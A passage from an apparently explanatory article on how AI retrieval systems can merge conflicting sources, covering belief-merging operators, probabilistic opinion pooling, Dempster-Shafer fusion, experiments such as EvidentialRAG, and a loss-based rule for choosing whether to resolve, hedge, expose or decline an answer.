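| World | Distances, largest first | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both failed | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Exactly one failed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
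| Neither failed | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 6 |

Summing the distances yields the account given by the three reports. Leximax selects the worlds where exactly one device failed, so the company is not liable in the merged account, although it is liable according to three of the four reports. The merged account also contradicts the one point on which all four reports agree, that the devices either both failed or both worked. Leximax would give the same result with 99 reports of a double failure and one denial, because it ranks a distance of 2 from one report as worse than a distance of 1 from all hundred.

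A language model could easily reword this result as "Either the valve or the alarm failed, but not both", which reads like an investigator's finding. Leximax satisfies all nine postulates, so a merge can be formally sound and still produce a position that no source took.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez discuss an extra condition, the disjunction property, that prevents this:

$$\text{If } \textstyle\bigvee E \text{ is consistent with } \mu, \text{ then } \Delta_\mu(E) \models \textstyle\bigvee E$$

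$\bigvee E$ means that at least one source's account is right, so the merged result has to stay within what some source allows. The paper argues that not every operator should satisfy this condition, because it rules out compromises, but gives a case where it makes sense. If several doctors propose different treatments, choosing one is better than mixing them. An operator called leximin satisfies both this condition and the nine postulates. It compares the smallest distances first, which favours worlds that match some sources exactly, and in the example it selects the double failure.

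Minimising the sum can also produce a position that no source holds. Suppose three reports on another accident each blame a different two of the three parts involved. Two reports then blame each part, so the sum is smallest for the world where all three failed, which contradicts every report. This result is easier to defend, because it is the most probable world if each author independently missed one fault. A system could reasonably mention it if the answer presents it as an inference and not as a report's finding.

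### Constraints, trust and belief revision

Belief revision is a special case of merging. Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that merging a single base under a constraint is the same as an AGM revision of that base by the constraint:

$$K*\mu = \Delta_\mu(K)$$

With the Hamming distance, this is Dalal's rule, and it implies that exactly one of the model's three memories about Tarnbeck is wrong. That calculation treats the timetable page as a constraint, which means assuming the page is correct. If the page is treated as a second base instead, the world where all three memories are right ties with the three worlds where one is wrong. The system can then conclude only that at most one memory is wrong, and the page may or may not be right.

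Any claim that a system treats as a constraint always overrides the pages that contradict it. The system should therefore reserve constraints for things it would accept whatever the pages contain, such as arithmetic or the fact that a bridge opens for the first time only once.

Standard operators treat the remaining sources as equally reliable. Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, argues that this is unwarranted when their reliability is unknown. One alternative is to accept only what holds under every possible assignment of reliabilities. Another is to assume that one source is completely reliable without specifying which. For the three original accident reports, the second approach again gives "the valve was faulty or the alarm was off".

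If the system has estimates of reliability, it can multiply each source's distances by a weight. Based on the earlier probability argument, a suitable weight is the logarithm of the odds factor, which makes a report of reliability 0.9 count about 3.5 times as much as one of 0.65. Konieczny and Pino Pérez warn that weights require a common scale. It is reasonable to assume one for identical sensors, but not for web authors who each state their own confidence.

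### Merging before or after asking the question

Merging starts from everything each source states, while judgment aggregation starts from the sources' answers to a fixed list of questions. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) compares merging the sources and then answering the questions with getting each source's answers and then combining them.

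A system can lose information if it answers a question from each source separately and then combines or compares the answers. Suppose two reports state only that the valve was faulty or the alarm was off, and a third states only that the valve was faulty or the alarm was on. No single report establishes whether the valve was faulty, so a system that checks each one separately gets no answer. Merging the full statements shows that the valve must have been faulty.

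The second order can also produce a conclusion when the sources favor none. Suppose four pages each give a different one of the four possible combinations of two yes-or-no claims, and the system puts three of the combinations to a vote. Each loses three to one. Rejecting all three leaves the fourth as the answer, even though three of the four pages reject it too. Merging by the sum of Hamming distances gives all four combinations a total of 4, so none is preferred.

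Everaere and colleagues proved in their earlier paper that the two orders can give results that contradict each other. This can happen with any of the usual distances, even if the aggregation rule keeps every consistent majority verdict. But if the questions cover every possible world, each merging operator has a matching aggregation rule that gives the same result.

### When merging finds the truth

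Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, distinguish two views of what a merge should do: represent the sources as well as possible (the synthesis view) or identify the true state of the world (the epistemic view). Only the synthesis view makes sense for the flat owners, because their preferences aren't true or false. Someone asking about an accident usually wants to know what happened, so the epistemic view fits better there.

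Under the epistemic view, Condorcet's jury theorem can be extended to sources that leave several possible worlds open. A source's reliability is the probability that the true world is among those it allows, and its incompetence is the highest probability that it allows any particular false world. If the sources are independent and alike, and their reliability exceeds their incompetence, the world that the most sources allow becomes almost certain to be the true one as the number of sources grows. Comparing reliability with incompetence keeps vague sources from counting as good evidence, because a source that allows every world scores 1 on both measures.

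One way to merge accounts is to choose the world that the most sources allow. This minimises the sum of drastic distances, which are 0 if a world fits a source and 1 if it doesn't. This operator passes the team's truth-tracking test, and so does leximin with any distance. The sum of Hamming distances and leximax with Hamming distances both fail.

Suppose, for example, that neither the valve nor the alarm failed, and that 40% of reports state this, 30% state that only the valve failed, and 30% state that both failed. The true account is the most common one, so the drastic distance selects it. But 60% of the reports state that the valve failed, and the sum of Hamming distances selects "only the valve failed", as does leximax. More reports in the same proportions would make this error more certain. The earlier argument for the Hamming sum does not apply, because it assumed that each report was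 more likely than not to be right about the valve.

The drastic distance treats two pages that agree on nineteen claims out of twenty as completely different accounts, so few long pages would support the same world. It seems better suited to sources that repeat one of a few complete stories, while the Hamming distance seems better suited to sources that make unrelated mistakes.

Truth-tracking can also require far more sources than a search provides. Everaere and colleagues simulated the drastic operator with seven basic claims and a reliability of 0.9. It needed about 40 sources to find the true world more than 90% of the time when incompetence was 0.6, 230 when it was 0.8 and 800 when it was 0.85. The queries Cattan and colleagues collected had about nine results each.

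A source may also misreport its beliefs to get a merged result it prefers, a problem Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007) examine in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, operators that use the Hamming distance are generally open to this manipulation, and those that use the drastic distance are not. Suppose Report C's author falsely states that the alarm was on. Under the Hamming sum, "only the valve failed" becomes the single closest world, and the company is cleared. Under the drastic distance, the lie replaces "only the alarm failed" with "neither failed" in a three-way tie, and liability remains possible. The drastic distance protects against one dishonest report, but not against an author who publishes the same false report ten times.

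### An experiment with film reviews

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, used distance-based merging to summarise film reviews. They wanted to separate the decision about what the critics think collectively from the job of putting it into words. Their system has three steps:

1. Extract. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each review and records a positive or negative opinion on seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.
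2. Merge. A program compares the 128 possible combinations of seven verdicts with the critics' opinions and selects the one with the smallest total distance. If several tie, it averages them.
3. Word. A language model turns each verdict into a short sentence and then combines the sentences into a summary, without seeing the reviews.

The test set had 914 films, with an average of 94 short reviews each. Critics directly opposed one another on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. Aghaebe and colleagues compared their system with two others. One, adapted from Fusion-of-N, put all the reviews into a single prompt and asked for a synthesis. The other had the model answer questions about the reviews before summarising them. GPT-4.1 then graded the summaries out of 10 on five criteria. These are the scores for contrast, which is supposed to measure how clearly a summary shows that critics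 disagreed.

| Model writing the summary | All reviews in one prompt | Questions first | Merging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | No result | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |

Merging made scores vary much less across models, from 5.13 to 6.79, compared with 1.18 to 6.68 for the single prompt. The improvement came almost entirely from the two Llama models, while the Qwen models barely changed and GPT-5 did worse. Some of the Llama models' low scores had little to do with disagreement. In the paper's worked example, both answered the single prompt with computer code or instructions for it instead of a summary. Merging gave them a much shorter and simpler task, and a plain list of vote counts might have helped them just as much.

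In this setup, merging gives the same result as majority voting, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as a way to balance opinions "rather than collapsing disagreement through majority voting". No constraints link the aspects, so the total distance is smallest when each verdict follows the majority on that aspect. If 60 critics like the plot and 34 dislike it, the merged value is 1, the same as if all 94 had liked it.

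Only an exact tie produces a verdict other than 1 or 0. If 47 critics like the plot and 47 dislike it, the two best worlds differ on the plot, and averaging them gives 0.5. The paper describes such a verdict as "mixed", but the prompt for putting verdicts into words explains only the values 1 and 0. Even if the model wrote "mixed", the number wouldn't show which critics disagreed, or whether those who disliked the plot also disliked the script.

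This makes the contrast scores hard to interpret. Except after a tie, the model that writes the summary receives no information about disagreement on any aspect, so it can only guess at it. The sample summaries praise a film's performances and criticise its plot, which is a contrast between aspects, not between critics. The grader may have rewarded sentences that used "despite" and "but". The same problem affects the scores for showing how common each opinion was, which were between 6.2 and 7.0 although the model never received the counts. The researchers also read the summaries of 50 films and found the same pattern as the grader, but they chose films on which the grader's scores had clearly differed.

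Averaging ties would be more harmful in a system with constraints. In the first accident merge, the three tied worlds average to 2/3 for a faulty valve, 2/3 for the alarm being off and 1/3 for liability. If the model reports anything above one half as "yes", its answer will be that both devices failed and the company is not liable, which is the incoherent verdict that merging should prevent. A system should describe each tied world separately and record which sources support it.

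### Errors and computing costs

Every merge depends on correct extraction. Aghaebe and colleagues list extraction among their limitations, since some critics don't mention every aspect. In a close case, one misreading can change the answer. If a model misreads Report B as saying that the alarm was off, then with a reliability of 0.65, the probability that the company is liable rises from 42% to 56%. The system has a chance of noticing the mistake if it also extracts Report B's conclusion, because a finding that both devices were at fault would seem to contradict, under the report's own rule, the conclusion that the company isn't liable. So liability is worth extracting even if the system doesn't use it to calculate the distance.

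Computing the merge can also be slow, because the number of possible worlds doubles with each basic claim. Seven claims give 128 worlds, twenty give about a million, and fifty give more than $10^{15}$. Without constraints, the Hamming sum avoids searching these worlds by taking a separate vote on each claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the computational complexity of the Hamming sum with constraints as high.

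The encyclopedia also describes Grandi's average-voter rule, which takes less computation and selects the source whose account has the smallest total distance from the others. Ten pages require only 45 comparisons between accounts, and the result always appears in at least one source. But the system adopts all of the chosen page's mistakes, including any that every other page contradicts.

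## Combining degrees of belief

Belief merging treats each claim on a page as true, false or open. It ignores how sure the source is, so "almost certain" counts the same as "likely". Opinion pooling uses these degrees of confidence. Suppose two local historians have studied the Tarnbeck bridge. One puts the probability that it opened in 1931 at 0.9, and the other at 0.3.

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the sources' probabilities for each claim $A$:

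$$P(A) = w_1P_1(A)+\dots+w_nP_n(A)$$

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With equal weights, the pooled probability is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60.

Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities for each possible answer $\omega$, using the weights as exponents. A constant $c$ then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(\omega) = c\,P_1(\omega)^{w_1}\cdots P_n(\omega)^{w_n}$$

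With equal weights, 1931 gets √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.520 and "not 1931" gets √(0.1 × 0.7) = 0.265. Dividing 0.520 by their sum gives 0.66.

Geometric pooling gives extreme opinions more influence. If the first historian's figure were 0.999, linear pooling would give 0.65 and geometric pooling 0.95. If any source gives an answer a probability of zero, the geometric pool does too, so a single overconfident page could rule out the right year.

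### What each average preserves

Linear pooling can treat each claim separately. If both historians give 1931 a probability of 0.5, the linear average is 0.5 whatever they think of other years. The result of geometric pooling also depends on how they divide the remaining probability among the other years. Suppose one historian gives 1934 and 1937 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The pooled probability of 1931 is then 0.56, higher than either historian's figure.

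Geometric pooling has the advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose both historians see a photograph that is four times as likely to exist if the bridge opened in 1931 as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities rise to 0.97 and 0.63, and the linear average of these is 0.80. But if a system averages first and then updates the pooled 0.60 on the photograph, it gets 0.86. Geometric pooling gives 0.89 in either order.

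Several theorems show how far these properties determine the rule. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, present one that Aczél and Wagner published in 1980 and McConway in 1981. It has two conditions:

- Independence: the pooled probability of each claim depends only on the sources' probabilities for that claim.
- Unanimity preservation: if all the sources have identical probabilities, the pooled probabilities are the same.

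Only linear pooling satisfies both conditions when there are more than two possible answers and the rule has to work for every combination of probabilities the sources might give. (The original proofs use a slightly different second condition, that a claim gets a probability of zero if every source gives it zero.) The weights must also be the same for every claim. If a system pools connected claims about dates and costs together, it can't trust the record office more on dates and the newspaper more on costs, because the pooled probabilities might not add up correctly.

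A pooling rule satisfies external Bayesianity if it gives the same result whether opinions are pooled before or after updating on shared evidence. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling is the only rule that does this. Without those conditions, other rules also qualify, including some whose weights depend on the opinions. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the rules that qualify.

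In another 1984 paper, Genest showed that the only rules with both kinds of property ignore every opinion but one. If the rule must also preserve unanimity, this follows because independence forces it to be linear, and a linear rule passes the photograph test in general only if one source has all the weight. The conflict doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no question, where geometric pooling also satisfies independence.

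These results are still milder than those for yes-or-no judgments. Dietrich and List's later paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (2017), points out that the same kinds of conditions lead to averaging for probabilities but to dictatorship for judgments. A system that averages probabilities claim by claim can't produce the incoherent verdict about the chemical tank.

Linear averaging can make two events look related even when every source treats them as unrelated. Suppose one report gives a probability of 0.9 that the valve was faulty and 0.9 that the alarm was off, and another gives 0.1 for each. Both reports treat the two failures as unrelated, so they put the probability of a double failure at 0.81 and 0.01. The linear averages are 0.5 for each failure and 0.41 for both, but two unrelated failures at 0.5 would have only a 0.25 probability of both happening. The higher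 figure is reasonable if one report is right about both devices and the system can't tell which report that is, because evidence of a faulty valve would then also make it more likely that the alarm was off. It is hard to defend if each report could be right about one device and wrong about the other.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have debated a similar problem. If two equally capable people examine the same evidence and reach different conclusions, should they change their minds when they find out they disagree?

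Conciliationists, such as David Christensen and Adam Elga, think that when two equally reliable people disagree, each should move towards the other's opinion. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic calculate their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45, and neither seems entitled to stay confident. On the strongest version, the Equal Weight View, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, which for probabilities suggests averaging the two.

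Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that splitting the difference can make irrational beliefs reasonable merely because people hold them. Suppose the two historians have read the same file, and it supports a probability of 0.3 for 1931. The second historian read it correctly, but the first misread it and arrived at 0.9. Splitting the difference moves both to 0.6, which is twice what the file supports. If both had misread it and arrived at 0.9, they would both stay there. On Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, the right response depends on the file as well as on the two opinions, so the historian who read it correctly may have to move less.

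The main objection to holding firm is that it begs the question. The historian who misread the file also believes that it supports their view, and could use the same reasoning to dismiss the other historian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* describes a principle, Independence, that rules out using the disputed reasoning to conclude that the other person made the mistake. It also mentions the analogy of two equally good thermometers that give different readings, where owning one of them is no reason to trust it over the other.

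Conciliationists can reply to Kelly that their view covers only how to respond to the disagreement and doesn't excuse the original misreading. That seems right, but it implies that splitting the difference may not give the probability the evidence supports.

An AI system is usually a third party to such disputes. If it has only the historians' two figures and no reason to prefer either historian, the case for giving the figures equal weight is strong. If it can open the file, it should read it, as Kelly's view implies. But the system can misread the file too, so its reading is a third opinion and doesn't settle the dispute.

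A system that splits the difference should also do so with all the sources at once, because taking them one at a time makes the result depend on their order. If it starts at 0.9 and moves halfway towards each of two pages that give 0.3, it ends at 0.45. If it starts from one of the pages instead and moves towards 0.9 last, it ends at 0.6. Averaging all three at once gives 0.5.

### When sources have different evidence

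Averaging gives the wrong answer when each source knows something that the others don't. Suppose two historians start with even odds that the date is 1931, examine unrelated documents, and each end up at 0.8. Each document has multiplied the odds by 4, so together they multiply them by 16, and the probability is 16/17, or about 0.94. Linear and geometric pooling both give 0.8, the same probability as one document alone.

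Dietrich and List call the appropriate rule multiplicative pooling. For a yes-or-no claim with shared starting odds of $O_0$, where the sources have reached odds of $O_1,\dots,O_n$, the pooled odds are

$$O = O_0 \times \frac{O_1}{O_0}\times\dots\times\frac{O_n}{O_0}$$

"Individualwise Bayesianity" requires the pooled result to be the same whether one source learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Multiplicative rules are the only ones that satisfy this condition, provided no source gives any answer a probability of zero.

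| Rule | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.8 | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.80 | A compromise between the sources |
| Geometric | 0.66 | 0.80 | Sources that interpret the same evidence differently |
| Multiplicative, from even odds | 0.79 | 0.94 | Sources with separate evidence |

The result in the last row depends heavily on the starting probability. If 1931 had started at 0.2 and each historian had separately raised it to 0.8, the combined probability would be 0.98. If it had started at 0.8, neither historian would have learned anything that changed it, and the combined probability would stay at 0.8. Web pages rarely give their authors' starting probabilities.

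Sources also often don't mention what evidence they share, and Bara proved that a system can't in general work that out from the reports alone. If one of the two historians at 0.8 had copied the other, the right combined figure, starting from even odds, would be 0.8, not 0.94. When sources are known to share some of their evidence, the system needs a figure in between, calculated using the corrections for dependence described earlier.

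### Leaving some belief unassigned

All these rules need a probability for every answer, even from a page with almost no information. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Each source distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of answers, and any mass on the set of all answers represents ignorance.

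Suppose the possible years are 1931, 1934 and 1938, and a fairly reliable page mentions only that the bridge opened in the early 1930s. The system might assign a mass of 0.7 to the set {1931, 1934} and 0.3 to the set of all three years. The theory gives two numbers for each claim. Belief is the total mass on sets that guarantee the claim, and plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it. For "1931 or 1934" these are 0.7 and 1, and for 1931 alone they are 0 and 1. Giving 1931 a single probability would mean favouring that year or splitting the mass arbitrarily.

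Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses. Each product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common. If they have none, the product counts as conflict, $K$, and the rule removes it by dividing everything else by $1-K$:

$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\varnothing} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

Lotfi Zadeh's famous example shows how badly this can go. One doctor gives illness A a mass of 0.99 and illness B 0.01. Another gives C 0.99 and B 0.01. These are the four products:

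| | Second doctor: C (0.99) | Second doctor: B (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: A (0.99) | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| First doctor: B (0.01) | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, illness B |

The conflict adds up to 0.9999, and the remaining 0.0001 supports B. Dempster's rule divides that 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes B certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Ronald Yager's rule skips the division and assigns the conflict to ignorance, leaving B with 0.0001 and "don't know" with 0.9999.

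Dempster's rule can be defended. The first doctor gave C no mass and the second gave A none, so if both are completely reliable, B is the only illness left. Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result. The mistake may be in the inputs, since no doctor is completely reliable. If each doctor reserves a mass of just 0.1 for ignorance and scales the rest down to match, Dempster's rule summarises the dispute sensibly, giving A and C 0.47 each, B only 0.01, and ignorance 0.05.

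Two recent systems use $K$ itself as a warning. *BayesRAG* (2026), which combines evidence from text, images and screenshots, sets its score to zero when the conflict is above a threshold. *ERA* (2026) computes the conflict between a model's memory and the retrieved text. Ignorance on either side lowers this conflict score, which helps distinguish a contradiction from a lack of information.

### EvidentialRAG

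Hossain and colleagues built their system, EvidentialRAG, around a rule between Dempster's and Yager's. It works in four steps:

1. Extract. A small model reads each of five retrieved passages and gives every candidate answer a score for evidence, from zero upwards.
2. Align. The system groups different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City".
3. Fuse. It converts the scores to masses and combines the passages one after another.
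4. Route. If the final mass on ignorance is below 0.35, a larger model answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it describes the disagreement, and from 0.65 it declines to answer.

If a passage has evidence scores $e_j$ for $M$ candidate answers, each answer gets a mass of $e_j/S$ and ignorance gets $M/S$, where $S$ is $M$ plus the sum of the scores. Suppose a passage from the Tarnbeck newspaper has a score of 8 for 1931 and 0 for 1934, and a passage from the record office has the reverse. Each passage then has a mass of 0.8 on its own year and 0.2 on ignorance.

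When the system fuses two passages, it sends a fraction $\lambda$ of the conflict to ignorance:

$$m(\text{ignorance}) = h+\lambda K$$

Here $h$ is the product of the two ignorance masses. The rest goes to the answers in proportion to their support. The default $\lambda$ is 0.6, and setting it to 1 gives Yager's rule. In the example, $K$ is 0.64 and $h$ is 0.04, so ignorance is 0.424 and each year gets 0.288. The system therefore reports the disagreement. If the two passages agreed, ignorance would be only 0.04 and the system would answer directly.

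The fusion step is flawed because its result depends on the order of the passages. Take three passages for 1931 and one for 1934, all with masses of 0.8 and 0.2. If the dissenting passage comes last, the final ignorance is 0.48 and the system reports the conflict. If it comes first, the final ignorance is 0.08 and the system answers "1931". A dissenting record office would thus be less likely to be mentioned if it ranked first in the search than if it ranked fourth. Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order.

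Hossain and colleagues tested the system on three datasets: CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with web pages; ConflictQA, where documents contradict what the model learned in training; and MuSiQue, where questions need several steps but the evidence doesn't conflict. They compared it mainly with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of retrieved passages and tries to fix a bad search. These are the results on CRAG's ambiguous subset, where the evidence is unreliable or contradictory.

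| System | Answers with a hallucination | Conflicts handled well |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 68.4% | 12.1% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| EvidentialRAG with Dempster's rule | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| EvidentialRAG, default | 34.8% | 51.2% |
| EvidentialRAG with Yager's rule | 35.2% | 49.8% |

With Dempster's rule (third row), the system did no better than Corrective RAG, so the gain depended on keeping the conflict rather than removing it by normalization. Using 0.6 instead of Yager's 1 made almost no difference.

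Part of the improvement came from answering less often. EvidentialRAG declined or gave no definite answer to 39.2% of the questions, compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG. The conflict-handling score also rewards answers that describe the disagreement and avoid a firm commitment, which the middle route instructs the model to do, and it doesn't measure whether the system identifies the correct side. However, a separate score for factual accuracy rose from 38.5 to 47.1, and on MuSiQue EvidentialRAG abstained less often than Corrective RAG, on 5.2% of the questions compared with 12.5%.

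The system used Llama-3-8B to score passages and Llama-3-70B to write answers, both from 2024. A current model might handle conflicts much better with a plain prompt, leaving less for the fusion step to improve. The system also treats all passages as equally reliable, and its formulas can count three reprints of the same text as three sources.

### Where the numbers come from

Every rule in this section needs numerical degrees of belief, which few web pages supply. EvidentialRAG gets them by prompting a model. On 100 passages, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's rankings of the evidence, which is good but doesn't show that claims given a mass of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Other systems ask the model how confident it is, which works only if its confidence responds properly to evidence.

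Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. For science questions, they took a supporting text and added negated versions of half its sentences. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 98.6% with the clean text and 97.7% with the contradictory one. GPT-3.5's was 94.3% and 94.5%. The models seem to have ignored the contradiction, but their accuracy hardly changed, so their confidence was no less justified than before. More worryingly, when GPT-3.5 received false working for arithmetic problems, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3% and its confidence rose from 74% to 93%.

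*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six small open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one document supporting each answer. Average accuracy was 82.5% when the correct document came first and 71.4% when it came second. Reversing the documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. Since the evidence was the same in both orders, at least one of the two probabilities behind each changed answer must have been wrong. A system could answer with the documents in both orders and treat a changed answer as a warning that its probabilities are unreliable.

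A model's confidence partly reflects how much its sources agree. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) checked claims against PubMed, Google and Wikipedia, and found that models were most confident when all three sources led to the same verdict and least confident when all three led to different ones.

Newer models also adjust their probabilities in the right direction when they receive a single new fact. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday inferences. A sentence that should raise or lower a probability moved it the right way by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. Introducing the same sentence with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the configurations. Some discount for hearsay makes sense, but in several models the phrase also made movement in the wrong direction more common.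 The dataset records only the direction in which each probability should move, so it can't be used to judge whether the movements were the right size.

How a model is asked for its estimate also matters. Single estimates tended to cluster at the ends of the scale, where further evidence can't move them. Asking for five weighted estimates made these extreme answers less common in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points, but in some configurations it also made the models respond less to new facts.

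The best models can do the arithmetic when a prompt states how reliable the sources are and how they depend on each other, so the hard part for them is finding the right inputs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did the arithmetic in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, but GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model running without reasoning, stayed much too close to the starting probability.

One of these inputs is how often the retrieved documents are right. It can't be worked out from the conflict mass $K$, which stays the same if the two sources swap places. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) show the harm in relying on a symmetric measure like this. They tested AdaCAD, which pushes a model towards a document more strongly the more the document changes the model's predictions. When the document was wrong, the push was about equally strong whether the model's own answer was right (0.375)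 or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer correctly from memory, it answered wrongly for 70% of the wrong documents with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

Pham and Tran's system estimates the reliability of each fact the model remembers, partly by asking for the fact six times and counting how often the model gives it. It then combines this estimate with a prior it is given for the share of documents that are right. The system scored higher than the best rival at every mixture of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points when scored as correct answers minus wrong ones. But Pham and Tran set the prior to the true share for this comparison. A deployed system would have to estimate that share, perhaps by checking a sample of its retrieved pages against known answers.

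## Choosing whether to resolve, hedge, expose or decline

Once a system has a probability $P$ that its leading answer is right, it can compare the expected loss to the reader from each form of answer. The losses below are illustrative, on a scale where an unhedged answer has a loss of 10 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.

| Form of answer | Expected cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | $10(1-P)$ | The reader bears the full cost of any error |
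| Hedge | $0.5+5(1-P)$ | The warning halves the cost of an error, but every hedge makes an answer a little less useful |
| Expose | $2$ | The reader has to weigh the sources |
| Decline | $4$ | The reader has to look elsewhere |

The system picks the form with the lowest loss. Resolving is better than hedging when $5(1-P)$ is less than 0.5, so the system should resolve when $P$ is above 0.9. Hedging is better than exposing when $5(1-P)$ is less than 1.5, so the system should hedge when $P$ is from 0.7 to 0.9 and expose when $P$ is below 0.7.

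Suppose three Tarnbeck pages give 1931, one gives 1934, and each has a reliability of 0.65. If the pages are independent, $P$ is 0.775. The expected loss is then 2.25 for resolving, about 1.63 for hedging and 2 for exposing, so the system should hedge. If the three pages are copies of one report, $P$ is 0.5. The expected loss is then 5 for resolving, 3 for hedging and 2 for exposing, so the system should expose the disagreement. A system that treats the copies as independent will hedge in favour of 1931, with a true expected loss of 3 instead of 2.

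The thresholds rise with the harm an error does. If an unhedged error does harm $L$ and a hedged one does half as much, the system should resolve the conflict when its confidence is above $1-1/L$ and expose it when its confidence is below $1-3/L$.

| Cost of a flat error | Resolve above | Expose below | Best form at 0.775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a pub quiz) | 0.50 | Never | Resolve |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Hedge |
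| 20 (a heritage application) | 0.95 | 0.85 | Expose |

With these penalties, declining is never the best choice, because exposing always has a lower penalty. This is realistic only if one of the exposed answers is probably right. Let $Q$ be the probability that the system's list includes the right answer, and let the penalty for exposing be $2+5(1-Q)$. Declining is then better than exposing when $Q$ is below 0.6. For example, if four anonymous comments give four different years and the system gives each a 10% chance, $Q$ is 0.4. The penalty is 5 for exposing, the same as for hedging, and 4 for declining. Listing the four years would also make the answer look well researched, even though the right year probably isn't among them.

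Pham and Tran use a simpler score, with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The best policy is to answer only when $P$ is above one half, which is a case of a rule that Chow published in 1970. They also prove that a policy fixed in advance, such as always following the documents, does worse than one that accounts for how often the documents are right. Suppose a system scores 70 when its documents are right and −70 when they are wrong, which is close to what several methods scored in their tests. If 90% of the documents are right, it averages 56. If 40% are right, it averages −14, which is worse than the 0 it would get by declining every question. An instruction to "always give one answer" or "always show both sides" has the same weakness.

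### When probability is not enough

The rule assumes that the question has a right answer. "Should Tarnbeck demolish its bridge?" may not have one. If nine pages in ten favour demolition, the 90% measures how popular the view is among those pages, not how likely it is to be true. The system should describe the positions, as the taxonomy of conflict types recommends for opinions. It can apply the rule to factual claims within the debate, such as the cost of repairs.

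Outdated information needs a different correction. If three old pages name Ms Hale as mayor and a new one names Mr Orr, the system should calculate $P$ for who is mayor now, and the old pages are weak evidence of that. It would usually answer "Mr Orr" even though more pages name Ms Hale.

How much harm a wrong answer does also depends on what the reader will do with it. Suppose a lorry driver asks how much clearance there is under a bridge. One page gives 4.2 metres and another 3.9, and the system assigns the higher figure a probability of 0.95. The system should tell the driver to plan for 3.9 metres and check the sign, even though that figure is probably wrong and the rule would have it answer "4.2 metres". A driver who wrongly relies on 4.2 could hit the bridge, which is much worse than taking an unnecessary detour because the system gave the lower figure.

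Someone studying how guidebooks have described the bridge wants to see the disagreement. If the loss from exposing it is only 0.2 for this reader, exposing is the best choice until $P$ reaches 0.98.

### Searching again or asking the user

A system can also postpone the choice and look for more evidence. When $P$ is 0.5, the best option is to expose the conflict, with a loss of 2. If the system can consult one more independent source with a reliability of 0.9, $P$ will rise to 0.9 for whichever year that source supports, and the expected loss will fall to 1. The search is worthwhile if its delay and expense add less than 1 to the loss. A source with a reliability of 0.65 would raise $P$ only to 0.65, and the system would still expose the conflict, so consulting that source alone would gain nothing.

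Research agents, however, often search less when they meet a conflicting document. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 tasks whose answers agents had to work out from records. In one task, an agent had to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The records were enough to identify the supplier, but no single document named it as the answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking trade review that named the wrong supplier.

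Adding one such document to each task cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, although every run retrieved at least one of the true records. When the researchers gave the model all the records directly, along with the false document, it got 91 of the 100 tasks right. So it could usually reconcile the evidence but tended to stop searching before it had enough.

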